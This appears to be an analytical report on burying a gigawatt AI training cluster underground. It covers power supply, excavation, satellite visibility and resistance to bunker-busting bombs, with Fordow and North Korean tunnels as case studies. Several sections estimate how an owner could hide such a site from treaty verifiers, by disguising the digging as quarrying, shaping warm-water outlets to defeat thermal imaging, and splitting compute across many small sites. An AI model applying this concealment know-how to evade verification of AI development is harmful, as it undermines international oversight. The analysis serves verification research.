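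The less efficient plant needs almost no cooling water because nearly all its waste heat leaves in exhaust at about 500°C. In the combined-cycle plant, about 100 MW of waste heat leaves through the stack and about 550 MW through a condenser, which turns the steam back into water. Cooling the condenser with river water would take more than half as much water as the cluster needs.

Small turbines also make it cheaper to keep spares. A one-gigawatt cluster needs 29 turbines of 35 MW each. If each is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 29 are available at once only 23% of the time (0.95^29). Adding seven spares provides 26% extra capacity, and at least 29 of the 36 turbines are then available 99.97% of the time, leaving the cluster short of power for about three hours a year. Three 500 MW combined-cycle units with the same availability, including one spare, would provide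 50% extra capacity but cover the load only 99.3% of the time. Spares help much less after an attack, because one bomb can destroy several turbines and a severed pipeline stops them all.

### Which parts could go underground

Generators, switches and transformers work well in caverns. The underground hydroelectric station at Churchill Falls in Canada has a capacity of more than 5 GW. Batteries could go underground too, though a battery fire would fill the tunnels with toxic smoke. Thomas reports that 176 battery containers will deliver 339 MW for two hours at a plant for Meta in Ohio. At that ratio, about 520 containers would power the example cluster for two hours.

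Gas turbines are harder to bury because they take in and exhaust so much air. At 10 meters per second, the intake air for the 40% plant would fill two large road tunnels. Heat expands the exhaust to about 5,600 cubic meters per second. At 20 meters per second, it would need 280 square meters of shaft with a heat-resistant lining. The combined-cycle plant would need about 110 square meters for intake and 70 for its much cooler exhaust. It would use less air than the fans at Krasnoyarsk-26 moved.

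A buried gas plant is therefore possible, but it would be dangerous to have near the data center. Leaked gas mostly disperses in the open, but in a cavern it can build up and explode. The owner would need a separate chamber for the turbines, and air intakes far enough from the exhaust stacks that staff did not breathe the fumes.

A pipe about 40 centimeters across could carry enough gas for the 40% plant at 50 times atmospheric pressure. The pipe is easy to bury, but pipelines have valves and compressor stations on the surface, often far from the customer. Unless the owner stores fuel on site, an attacker could stop the turbines by disabling that equipment, without approaching the mountain.

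The best reason to bury the turbines is that, like Lefdal's transformers, they are hard to replace. Thomas reports that the wait for new ones extends beyond 2029 in some cases. The intakes, stacks, pipeline and any outlet for the condenser's heat would still be exposed.

### Reactors in rock caverns

A reactor needs no combustion air or pipeline, and one load of fuel typically lasts a year or more. But it requires a larger heat sink, because the example cluster would release 3,000 MW of heat on site with its own nuclear plant, three times as much as with grid power. A river that absorbed this heat and could warm by at most 3°C would need a flow of 240 cubic meters a second instead of 80.

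Engineers in Western Europe built several power reactors in rock, all smaller than this. Sweden ran the Ågesta reactor in a cavern south of Stockholm from 1964 to 1974, supplying about 10 MW of electricity and 55 MW of heat to the suburb of Farsta. In 1969, water from a broken cooling pipe flooded electrical equipment at the plant. A broken seawater pipe would pose the same threat to the Lefdal data center.

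The Lucens reactor, built in a cavern in Switzerland, produced about 6 MW of electricity from 30 MW of heat. In January 1969, corrosion blocked the flow of coolant in part of the reactor, some of the fuel melted and a pressure tube burst. The cavern kept most of the radioactive material from escaping, and this kind of containment is the main peacetime argument for building reactors in rock. But the reactor never ran again, and cleaning up the cavern took years. If a computing hall shared tunnels or ventilation with such a reactor, the owner might lose the chips to contamination from an accident, even if the site was never bombed.

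The closest precedent in size is Chooz A in France, which produced about 300 MW from 1967 to 1991. Its reactor was in a cavern beside the river Meuse, while its turbines were outside. Four plants of that size would power the example cluster, and a fifth would allow one to shut down for refueling.

An attack on the cooling system is more dangerous for a reactor than for a computing hall. Chips stop producing heat when the power goes off, but the radioactive material in a reactor keeps producing it. A reactor that had been running at 3,000 MW would still give off about 200 MW of heat just after shutdown and roughly 15 MW a day later. Without enough cooling, the fuel could melt, so the owner would have to protect an emergency cooling system even after abandoning the training run.

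### Small reactors in late 2026

Developers of small modular reactors plan to build them largely in factories and often name data centers as future customers. Russia and China already run commercial plants of this type, but most of the reactor capacity that American AI companies have announced has not been built.

| Project | Electric power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Akademik Lomonosov, Russia | 70 MW | Operating since 2020, on a barge |
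| HTR-PM, China | about 200 MW | In commercial operation since 2023 |
| Linglong One, China | 125 MW | Commercial operation scheduled for the first half of 2026 |
| Darlington, Canada | 300 MW | Under construction, with a target of 2030 |
| Oklo campus for Meta, Ohio | 1,200 MW | Company target of about 2030 |
| Deep Fission, United States | 15 MW per reactor | Company plan for reactors in boreholes |

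Even with Linglong One running, the three Russian and Chinese plants would produce about 400 MW, less than half of what the example cluster draws. Thomas found the same gap between promises and construction at larger nuclear projects. Fermi America, a Texas developer, has announced four full-size reactors totaling 4.5 GW, but its first 2 GW will come entirely from gas. Meta has signed several nuclear agreements, but its partner is building a 400 MW gas plant in Ohio.

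Two of the projects in the table would put reactors below ground. At Darlington, most of the reactor building will sit in a shaft about 35 meters deep, with no rock above it. Deep Fission plans to lower each reactor about 1.6 kilometers down a narrow borehole. The example cluster would need 67 of these reactors, not counting spares. The rock would protect them very well, but their steam would drive turbines on the surface, where the condensers would also sit and the plant would still have to release 2,000 MW of waste heat.

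## Kumchang-ri, Project 816 and the visibility of large excavations

In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American spy satellites had photographed thousands of North Koreans tunneling into a mountain, and that intelligence analysts expected a secret nuclear reactor to go inside. A new reactor would have broken the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium program in return for energy aid.

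The mountain was at Kumchang-ri, in northwestern North Korea. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, a profile from an American nuclear security nonprofit, lists the reasons for suspecting a nuclear site there. Satellite images had shown tunnels and pipelines under construction since 1989. The heaps of excavated material suggested a space big enough for a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant, and the dams and pipeline could have been part of a cooling system. The military crew doing the work had also built Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear center.

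Some claims went much further. The Federation of American Scientists page *Kumchangni* repeats South Korean reports of a 400,000-cubic-meter excavation that could hold a 200 MW reactor. An opposition politician in Seoul predicted that North Korea would soon have enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

### What the inspectors found

North Korea first said it was storing food in the tunnels and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. After an agreement in March 1999, a team of 14 visited in May. NTI reports that North Korea then received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million. The United States insisted that this aid was purely humanitarian, though according to the Arms Control Association, the United States also offered a pilot program for growing potatoes.

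The team spent three days at the site and measured every underground area in the main complex. The State Department's report, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), describes a large complex of tunnels, nearly all still bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. North Korea had had nine months since the newspaper story to remove equipment, but a crew would normally line and wire a reactor hall before putting machinery in it. According to FAS, the department concluded that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor, though they could hold one after substantial changes. A second team visited in May 2000 and found the tunnels still empty and unfinished, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

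The analysts correctly identified the excavation, but they appear to have been wrong about the reactor. The tunnels' purpose is still unknown. NTI cites a defector who said that they vented fumes from a uranium mill, but the mill was about 30 km away, and there is no mention of such venting in the official accounts of the two visits.

*North Korea's Underground Construction* (Quinones, 1998) urged caution before anyone had visited Kumchang-ri. C. Kenneth Quinones, a former State Department official, had made thirteen trips to North Korea and had seen how ordinary underground digging was there. At the mountain resort of Myohyang-san, thousands of workers and huge piles of crushed granite marked the site of a museum for gifts to Kim Jong-il. Near Unsan, people were tunneling for gold.

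In 1997 he had flown by helicopter close to the reported site and noticed nothing unusual, but he had probably flown over the wrong area. The newspaper had placed the site northeast of Yongbyon, and Kumchang-ri is to the northwest.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, suggests responding to ambiguous evidence in steps: first a request for clarification, then a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, and finally a demand that a cluster temporarily stop work, or partial penalties. The Kumchang-ri dispute was settled at the second step, but only because North Korea agreed to let inspectors in. A state that was burying a training cluster to protect its technical secrets might refuse.

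### Thousands of other tunnels

Estimates of the number of underground sites in North Korea range from 2,500 to 14,000, partly because people count different things. Jacob Bogle, who studies satellite images, counts more than 2,500 publicly verified sites, most of them artillery positions, factories, storage sites, air bases and parts of missile bases. The estimate of 14,000 includes civilian bomb shelters and covered bunkers, according to Bogle's *The Largest Underground Sites in North Korea* (2022). A South Korean officer gave the American estimate as 6,000 to 8,000 in an article reported on by Stars and Stripes.

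Bogle estimates the size of a site from the spoil heaps outside and the distances between entrances, but both can mislead. At many sites, the builders have carted the spoil away to hide how much they dug, and two entrances far apart may belong to one long tunnel or to a large complex. At the Tonghungsan machine plant, he gets 291,000 square meters by connecting the visible entrances and spoil piles. If there are several levels, he gets up to 400,000, about the floor area of the Abilene data center. He warns that the usable space must be smaller.

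A site's purpose can remain unclear from images for decades. Hagap, another North Korean complex, became publicly known in 1998 as a suspected uranium enrichment plant. In 2022, Bogle still could not say whether it was an enrichment plant or a national archive.

Richelson's *Underground Facilities* (2012) cites a 2001 report to the US Congress that said American intelligence suspected there were more than 10,000 hardened or buried targets worldwide. The office that analyzes them grew from 20 people in 1997 to 240 in 2009. Richelson distinguishes detecting a site from determining its purpose, its contents and how an attacker could damage it. Satellites are most useful for detection.

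### How Fordow came to light

American intelligence did identify the purpose of Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant near Qom, before it opened. In September 2009, the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was secretly building the plant. Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about it a few days earlier, apparently because it had learned that others knew. When inspectors visited in October, construction was well advanced but there were no centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

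American officials said they had watched the site for several years. At first the tunnels could have had many uses, but the officials said other intelligence, which they have never fully explained, persuaded them that centrifuges would go inside. The IAEA later said that commercial satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, so the digging had been visible for years before anyone outside the intelligence agencies called the site an enrichment plant.

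Exposure did not stop the Fordow project. Richelson reports that 348 centrifuges were enriching uranium there by January 2012. Libya may have reacted differently to a similar disclosure. In April 1996, the US Defense Department announced that Libya was building an underground chemical weapons plant at Tarhunah, and by late June work outside the site had reportedly stopped.

Fordow was also much easier to hide than a training cluster would be. Iran designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges, which probably need no more than a megawatt or so. The example cluster would draw about a thousand times as much.

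### Project 816

China's Project 816 is a more useful guide than Fordow to what a large excavation requires. China began the project in 1966 inside a mountain near Fuling, now part of Chongqing, to house a plutonium reactor and a plant for extracting the plutonium. Richelson gives its floor area as 104,000 square meters and calls it the world's largest man-made cave. The government canceled it in 1982, when it was about 85% complete, and a fertilizer plant later took over the site.

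According to common Chinese accounts, more than 60,000 soldiers and workers removed about 1.5 million cubic meters of rock, and the project cost 740 million yuan. That was between $300 million and $400 million at the official exchange rates of the period, though prices in a planned economy are a poor guide to what the work would cost a company today. The labor figure is probably the total who served there over the years, not the number present at once.

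Project 816's builders removed an average of about 1,800 cubic meters of rock a week over sixteen years. A single modern tunneling crew with drilling rigs, explosives and large loaders can remove more than twice as much. But the builders also had to line the rooms and install equipment, and political upheaval slowed many projects of the time, so Project 816 is a better guide to the size of the job than to how long it would take now.

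### How much rock the example cluster would displace

The simplest estimate takes the 370,000 square meters of floor at Abilene, which has nearly the same IT load as the example cluster, and puts all of it underground. Suppose that the halls are 20 meters wide, 500 meters long and 8 meters high on average, including the arched roof. The cluster would need 37 of them:

370,000 m² × 8 m ≈ 3.0 million m³

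If 20 meters of rock separate each hall from the next, the row of halls is 1,460 meters long. Two tunnels running the length of the row, one at each end of the halls, and four 500-meter access tunnels total about 5 km. With a cross-section of 100 square meters, they add 500,000 cubic meters of excavation.

Land in Texas is cheap, so Crusoe had little reason to save floor space. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says about 2,000 square meters is enough for a 10 MW AI data center. The middle column of the table is based on a hundred times that area, or 200,000 square meters. The last column shows the result if racks drew 600 kW instead of 130 kW and all the floor space at Abilene shrank in proportion.

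Broken rock takes up about 1.5 times as much room as solid rock, an increase engineers call swell. The table assumes trucks that carry 20 cubic meters, or 36 tonnes. It also assumes that each crew advances 40 meters a week by blasting, which removes 4,000 cubic meters of rock. Road tunnels in good rock commonly advance 30 to 60 meters a week. Four crews would dig the access tunnels first, and ten would work on the rest.

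| | Abilene's floor area | Compact layout | 600 kW racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 370,000 m² | 200,000 m² | 80,000 m² |
| Halls | 3.0 million m³ | 1.6 million m³ | 0.64 million m³ |
| Tunnels | 0.5 million m³ | 0.36 million m³ | 0.26 million m³ |
| Total rock removed | 3.5 million m³ | 2.0 million m³ | 0.9 million m³ |
| Spoil | 5.2 million m³ | 2.9 million m³ | 1.4 million m³ |
| Truckloads | 260,000 | 150,000 | 68,000 |
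| Digging time | 22 months | 13 months | 7 months |

Even the smallest design needs more than twice the excavation that South Korean reports attributed to Kumchang-ri, and the largest needs more than twice the excavation of Project 816.

The last column is a lower limit, because transformers, switches and pumps still have to handle a full gigawatt however dense the racks are. Shrinking only the rack rooms would save about 20,000 square meters of floor and 160,000 cubic meters of rock excavation, or about 5% of the total in the first column. The actual saving depends on how tightly engineers can pack the supporting equipment.

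The figures are also for a cluster that gets its power from outside and releases its heat into a river or the sea. Tunnels for the cooling water would add almost no digging. Air ducts for dry cooling would add more than any total in the table, and a reservoir to absorb one day's heat would add between 0.7 million and 2.1 million cubic meters.

The digging time depends on the rock. The largest design would take 29 months to dig at 30 meters a week and 14 months at 60. Faults or heavy groundwater could stop some crews altogether. Abilene took 29 months to build on the surface, so the schedule would only double even if all other work waited for the slower dig to finish. Hendrycks and colleagues expected the schedule to grow three- to fivefold. Lining the halls and moving equipment through tunnels could account for some of the difference.

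### Hiding the spoil

With all ten crews at work, about 430 loaded trucks would leave the mountain every day, one every three and a half minutes around the clock. Denser racks would end this traffic sooner but would not reduce the number of trucks per day. The owner could reduce it by using fewer crews, but would then wait longer for the cluster.

The spoil from the largest design would cover 52 hectares if piled 10 meters high, and the spoil from the smallest would cover 14. Bogle used satellite images to measure a North Korean spoil heap of about 6,300 cubic meters and saw it grow from year to year. The pile from the smallest design would have more than 200 times that volume. An owner could use the rock in roads, dams or concrete, but would still have to truck it there.

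A working mine or quarry would be a better disguise. The largest design produces about 9 million tonnes of spoil in 22 months, an amount a big quarry might also move. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) suggest disguising the construction of an underground data center as mining or civil engineering. They think this would be easier to conceal than building on the seabed, which takes specialized shipyards and cable-laying ships, but they did not model an underground site. An owner could avoid most of the digging by using a disused mine as large as Lefdal, but very few mines are that large.

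### Cooling equipment and heat

After the trucks have gone, analysts can still search satellite images for cooling equipment. The best measurement of what satellites can detect comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that tries to recognize AI data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. They infer that satellites can usually detect a site with about as much computing power as 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but acknowledge that this figure rests on one analysis.

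The result would not apply to a buried site cooled with river water, which would have no rows of chillers or cooling towers to photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner who actively tries to hide could conceal 10,000 H100-equivalents and perhaps 100,000, though the larger site would be difficult. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, also describes sites above 100,000 as hard to hide. Both claims are judgments, but the example cluster has about 400,000 GPUs, each more powerful than an H100, which puts it well above the range that either paper describes as feasible to hide.

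A thermal camera might still find the warm water, as Landsat did at Krasnoyarsk-26. Teague and colleagues cite a study in which satellites followed the warm water from a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 km. That is a measurement, but the plant releases its water at the surface in one place. For an underwater data center, they calculated the slowest current that would keep the sea surface from warming noticeably:

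v = P ÷ (C × ΔT × w × d)

P is the heat, w is the width of the release area, and d is the depth to which the heat mixes. C is the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of sea water by one degree, about 4 million joules, and ΔT is the largest warming that natural variation would hide, which they put at 0.3°C. For 200 MW released over a width of 100 meters and mixed 10 meters deep, the current must flow at 0.17 meters a second, a speed common along open coasts.

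With the same width and depth, the example cluster would need a current of 0.83 meters a second, as fast as a strong tide. If it released its water through a perforated pipe 500 meters long, a current of 0.17 meters a second would again be enough. The calculation is accurate only to an order of magnitude because real water mixes unevenly, but it suggests that a coastal owner who planned the outlet carefully could keep even a gigawatt of heat from showing on a thermal image.

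### Power lines, chips and staff

Hiding the power supply would be harder. A gigawatt normally arrives on several high-voltage lines, and towers leading to a mountainside with no visible factory would attract attention. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that electricity records could reveal a data center, because it draws nearly the same power day and night. A 10 MW data center would blend in with hundreds of others, as well as smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, but very few customers of any kind draw a gigawatt. Foreign analysts would need the power company's records, however, and a hostile state would not hand them over.

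Koopmanschap and Barten think a site could avoid this kind of monitoring relatively easily by generating power off the grid. That is plausible for a small site, but the owner of a gigawatt site would have to hide something like the turbine yard at Southaven or a large nuclear plant and its waste heat.

Sensors on the ground can pick up vibrations from underground pumps and fans. They have to be close to the site, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten did not estimate a range or a minimum size for this method, and they note that damping the vibrations could defeat it.

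The chips can also be traced, because only a few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors should track chips from the factory onward and not rely on finding secret buildings. Sales records already show who owns many of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but had identified the facilities for only 15% of the total.

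Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That might be enough to fill the example cluster, so the count alone can't rule out a hidden site of that size. But one owner would have to have collected a large share of those chips without any seller or shipper revealing it, though a state that made its own chips would leave less evidence abroad.

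The people who build and run the site are the remaining risk to secrecy. Digging crews, electricians and truck drivers would all know something, and a working cluster needs constant repairs. Teague and colleagues cite a report in which Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, the example cluster would have about 190 a day. Software could handle many of them, but the site would still need technicians and spare parts every day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblower programs as useful for checking almost any treaty rule. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured how often such programs would expose a secret data center. Workers in a closed military town would also take a far greater risk by talking than employees of an American company.

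A state that cared mainly about secrecy might therefore avoid a gigawatt site. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 H100 chips, which would draw about 6 MW, and link twenty such sites to train one large model. They base this on early progress in training across distant sites, not on a test at that scale. The twenty sites would draw about 120 MW in total. To match the example cluster's power, the state would have to hide 167 such sites, each with its own staff and deliveries.

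## Fordow and the limits of protection by depth

Fordow was kept secret until it was exposed in 2009, and from then on it depended on the mountain for protection. In June 2025 the United States attacked it with the heaviest bunker-busting bombs in service. The attack is the closest case there is to a test of deep burial against the weapons designed to defeat it, but Iran has restricted inspectors' access since then, so outsiders have had to judge the result mostly from satellite images.

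### A small hall under a mountain

The best description of the plant comes from Iranian design drawings that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) matched the drawings to satellite images of the site. The main hall is 250 meters long and 13 meters wide. The drawings show blast traps behind the entrances, spaces meant to catch the pressure and debris from a bomb exploding at a tunnel mouth. The plant had room for 16 cascades, or linked groups, of 174 centrifuges each, and Iran had installed about 2,700 centrifuges by early 2014.

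Estimates of Fordow's depth are similar. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports at least 80 meters. Gulf News' *Inside Iran’s Fordow nuclear site* reports 80 to 90 meters and describes five tunnels. The agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, since news reports often repeat one another's figures and the depth of a long hall varies with the slope above it.

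Iran has not published the plant's electrical load, but it can be roughly estimated. *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, a paper in *Science & Global Security*, assumes that 1,000 centrifuges draw about 200 kW. At that rate, a full set of 2,784 centrifuges would draw a little under 0.6 MW. Lighting and ventilation would add to that, and newer centrifuges may use more, but even doubling the estimate would hardly affect the comparison with the example cluster.

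| | Fordow | Example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 3,250 m² (main hall) | 200,000–370,000 m² |
| Power | about 0.6 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Heat per square meter of floor | about 170 W | 2,700–5,000 W |
| Cooling air at a 15°C rise | about 31 m³/s | 55,000 m³/s |
| Water to absorb one day's heat, warming by 10°C | about 1,150 m³ | 2.1 million m³ |

The cluster would need roughly 60 to 110 times as much floor as Fordow's main hall, but about 1,800 times as much power.

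### How a penetrator gets through rock

Most of a penetrator's weight is its casing. Only about a sixth of the GBU-57's 13.6 tonnes is explosive, and the rest is largely a thick steel body with a hard, pointed nose. The bomb is guided by satellite as it falls from high altitude, and its momentum drives the nose into the ground, crushing the rock ahead and pushing it aside. A delayed fuse then sets off the explosive underground.

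How far a bomb penetrates rock depends partly on its weight per unit of cross-section, because the rock resists the nose over the area of the hole while the bomb's whole weight pushes from behind. The GBU-57 is about 0.8 meters across and has 27 tonnes behind each square meter. An ordinary 900 kg penetrator about 0.37 meters across has only about eight. Making a bomb twice as long and twice as wide doubles its weight per square meter but multiplies its total weight by eight. A GBU-57 scaled up this way would weigh 109 tonnes, far more than any bomber can carry. Making the bomb longer without widening it adds less weight, but the bomb is then more likely to bend or snap if it strikes at an angle.

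A faster bomb also penetrates deeper, up to a point. At around a kilometer per second, even very hard steel begins to deform or wear away against strong rock, and the bomb may break up before it detonates. A free-falling bomb reaches about a third of that speed.

The third factor is the ground. Intact granite resists far more than soil or spoil, but cracks or weathered layers can make it much weaker than a laboratory sample. Engineers therefore have to drill into a mountain before deciding how much protection it offers.

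CSIS gives the GBU-57's reported reach as 60 meters "into the ground" without specifying the material. Other figures in the press are 18 meters of concrete, 40 meters of moderately hard rock and 8 meters of very strong concrete. These figures seem contradictory mainly because they describe different materials, which writers often omit when they repeat the numbers. The United States keeps the detailed test results secret, so outsiders can't confirm the figures.

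If a hall lies under 80 meters of rock, a bomb that penetrated 60 meters would explode 20 meters above the ceiling, close enough to do serious damage, while one that stopped at 40 meters would explode 40 meters above it. To reach deeper, attackers can aim a second bomb into the first one's crater, a method CSIS calls "double tapping", but the second bomb has to land within a meter or two of the first, and loose rubble partly refills the hole.

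### Ground shock

A bomb can ruin a buried plant without breaking into it. When an explosive goes off on the surface, most of its energy escapes into the air. Below ground, much more of it enters the rock as a pressure wave. When the wave reaches the ceiling of a hall, it can throw off slabs of rock, although steel bolts and a concrete lining may hold them in place. Even if the ceiling holds, the wave jolts the floor and everything bolted to it.

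Centrifuges are unusually sensitive to this. The outer surface of the rotor moves at 350 meters a second in the P-1, an older Pakistani design, and at 500 in its successor. A rotor that touches its casing at these speeds destroys itself. Iran Watch, a research project that tracks Iran's weapons programs, notes that a sudden loss of power can also wreck a running centrifuge. Centrifuges that were installed but switched off would have been less vulnerable, and Iran had nearly 4,000 of these across its three enrichment plants.

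Shock mounts, usually springs with dampers, protect equipment by letting the floor move without carrying the machine along at once. If the floor suddenly moves at speed v, and the mounted machine would naturally bounce f times a second, then its greatest acceleration a and its greatest movement relative to the floor d are roughly:

a = 2π × f × v and d = v ÷ (2π × f)

Suppose the floor suddenly starts moving at one meter per second. A rack on a stiff frame that vibrates 30 times a second undergoes about 19 times the acceleration of gravity and shifts by 5 millimeters. On soft springs that bounce twice a second, the acceleration falls to 1.3 times gravity, but the rack swings 8 centimeters. Manufacturers typically rate running servers for shocks of a few times gravity, so the rack might survive only on the springs.

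That protection requires room for the racks to move, so each would need a gap around it, flexible hoses and slack cables. A liquid-cooled rack also weighs well over a tonne. The builders could put an entire floor on springs to avoid fitting 6,400 racks separately. Pumps, transformers and the main water pipes would need mounts too, because one cracked coupling could flood a hall of undamaged chips. Springs would not protect the equipment if the ceiling collapsed.

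### Twelve bombs on two shafts

Early on 22 June 2025, seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 GBU-57s in the weapon's first use in combat. Twelve fell on Fordow and two on the enrichment plant at Natanz, where the main halls are only eight meters below ground.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the plan four days later. The planners had chosen two ventilation shafts and assigned six bombs to each. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete shortly before the attack, and the first bomb at each was meant to break the cover. The next four were meant to fall down the open shaft at more than 1,000 feet (305 meters) per second and explode inside the complex. The sixth was a spare. Caine said blast and pressure traveling through the open tunnels would do most of the damage.

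Satellite images are consistent with this account. They show six craters for twelve bombs, so several bombs must have entered holes made by earlier ones. But the images do not show the underground halls, and the claim that the bombs exploded where the planners intended relies on statements by the US government, which dropped them.

If Caine's description is accurate, the bombs did not have to penetrate 80 meters of rock. They also avoided the blast traps, which guarded against explosions at the tunnel mouths, because they came in from above. CSIS infers from the precision of the attack that the United States and Israel knew the layout well and may have had blueprints. They very probably did, since the archive Israel seized in 2018 contained tunnel drawings. Albright and his coauthors published some of these drawings the following year.

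### Disputed damage

Officials began disagreeing about the results within days.

| Assessment | Condition of the sites | Effect on the nuclear program |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked early report | Damaged, not destroyed | Delay of a few months |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | Severe damage | Delay of about two years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Fordow inoperable | Delay of many years |
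| IAEA | Enormous damage; Fordow's centrifuges no longer working | Some enrichment possible within months |
| Iran | At first "quite superficial", later "significant and serious" | – |

Reading the two columns separately resolves much of the disagreement. Fordow can be out of action while Iran still has uranium and spare centrifuges elsewhere, so heavy damage to the plant may delay the program only briefly. The leaked report was also preliminary, and every government in the table had a reason to prefer one answer. Avaz's *Pojavile se nove fotografije* relays an account from New York Times sources, who described Fordow as seriously damaged but not completely destroyed.

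The claim that the centrifuges broke is better supported than the claim that the halls collapsed. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, based his judgment of the damage on the size of the bombs and the centrifuges' sensitivity to vibration. Iran Watch presumes that many were destroyed by direct hits, shock or power loss, and the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* reaches a similar conclusion about the roughly 18,000 centrifuges that had been running at Natanz and Fordow. All three conclusions rest on physics rather than a count of broken machines.

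Iran's nuclear plants appear to have stayed largely idle since they were attacked. In November 2025 its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the country was not enriching uranium because of the attacks, according to The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme*. He had diplomatic reasons to say so, but in July 2026 the Israeli outlet Ynet reported that satellite images showed almost no activity at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, another nuclear site. A plant that has been quiet for a year may be wrecked, or its owner may see no point in repairing a target that the Americans know how to hit, but in either case the attack has kept it from operating.

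### The 2026 war and Pickaxe Mountain

The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 has added little public evidence about Fordow. The first satellite-confirmed strikes on a nuclear site hit Natanz around 1 March. The Greek outlet Dnews reported that they destroyed two entrance buildings for staff and the building over the only vehicle ramp to the underground halls. Those halls were already out of use, so the aim may have been to stop Iran from recovering equipment. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cited experts who considered the key sites badly damaged but thought Iran might still have enough enriched uranium, if processed further, for up to ten bombs.

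Neither country is known to have bombed the newer complex that analysts call Pickaxe Mountain, two kilometers south of Natanz. Iran announced it in 2020, after suspected Israeli sabotage of a centrifuge workshop, and said it would assemble centrifuges there. Albright, Burkhard and Hannah judged in *Iran’s Natanz Tunnel Complex* (2022) that its halls would lie deeper than Fordow's and could be much larger than the workshop they were meant to replace.

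Nobody outside Iran knows how deep the tunnels are. CSIS cites estimates of 80 to 100 meters, while the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, drawing on Reuters, reports at least 100. CSIS objects that such estimates rely on the volume of spoil, which is the same whether a tunnel runs level, up or down. The mountain's height above the portals is a better guide, but it gives the depth only if the tunnels are level. A tunnel that descends at a 10% slope for 500 meters ends 50 meters lower than a level one.

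Iran seems to have learned from Fordow. CSIS found that the portals bend in a U, which stops a missile from flying straight down the tunnel and weakens any blast that enters. In the first half of 2026, Iran paved the roads, hardened the portals further and removed spoil. CSIS interprets this work as a shift from digging to fitting out the interior. It is unknown whether the ventilation shafts are better protected than Fordow's.

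In July, Israel National News' *Israeli assessment* (2026) reported that Israel believed the United States could not destroy the complex. That month, President Trump said he would hit it soon, and in October he said he could "knock it out fast". At the start of November, Outlook India's *Trump’s Pickaxe Mountain Threat* still listed it as untouched.

The United States and Israel had reasons besides the granite to wait before striking Pickaxe Mountain. Ben-Yishai (2026) argued in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* that a strike would require proof of nuclear activity, planning accurate to within meters and a fresh stock of bombs, since the United States had used so many in 2025. Israeli intelligence says that Iran moved centrifuges into the mountain in autumn 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this and doubts that the site can enrich uranium yet, which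 would make it a less urgent target than a working plant. Pickaxe therefore shows that depth can make an attacker hesitate, but not whether the halls would survive a strike.

### What a training cluster could copy

Fordow could be nearly sealed because it made little heat. Cooling it would take 31 cubic meters of air a second, which fits through a shaft about two meters across. If the shaft were closed, a modest water tank could absorb the plant's heat. The rock could also absorb it all for several days before the walls warmed by 20°C, assuming a hall six meters high with bare walls and about 9,500 square meters of rock surface. The example cluster would need more than a thousand times as much wall to absorb its heat for a single day within the same limit.

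Fordow had modest needs, yet it still had two shafts that bombs could enter. A cluster cooled by dry air would need the equivalent of 110 large road tunnels to the surface, and that many openings would largely defeat the purpose of digging deep.

If river water cooled the cluster, the heat would leave through pipes just over three meters across, not much wider than Fordow's air shaft, and the builders could bend the pipes and place their outer ends under water. So a gigawatt site doesn't necessarily need much larger holes than a small one. But it would have to shut down about 15 minutes after the water stopped, while Fordow could have gone on for days.

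Centrifuges need little cooling, but the Natanz plant still depended heavily on outside equipment. At 200 watts each, the roughly 15,000 machines running there would have drawn about 3 MW. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Prioritizes Removal and Dispersal of Industrial Chillers at Natanz*, Israel knocked out the main substation, a second, concealed one and two backup gas turbines. Iran later removed and dispersed the plant's industrial chillers, apparently because it feared more strikes and could not easily replace the chillers. A data center with over 300 times the load could hardly avoid the same dependence.

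With the floor area of Abilene, the cluster's halls and the rock between them would take up about 730,000 square meters, so the owner would need a mountain broad enough to give them all good cover. Fordow's single hall could go under the thickest part of a ridge. But having many halls would limit the damage from one bomb. If blast doors kept the pressure out of the other halls, a bomb that wrecked one of the 37 would leave most of the chips intact, and training could resume on them once power and cooling were working.

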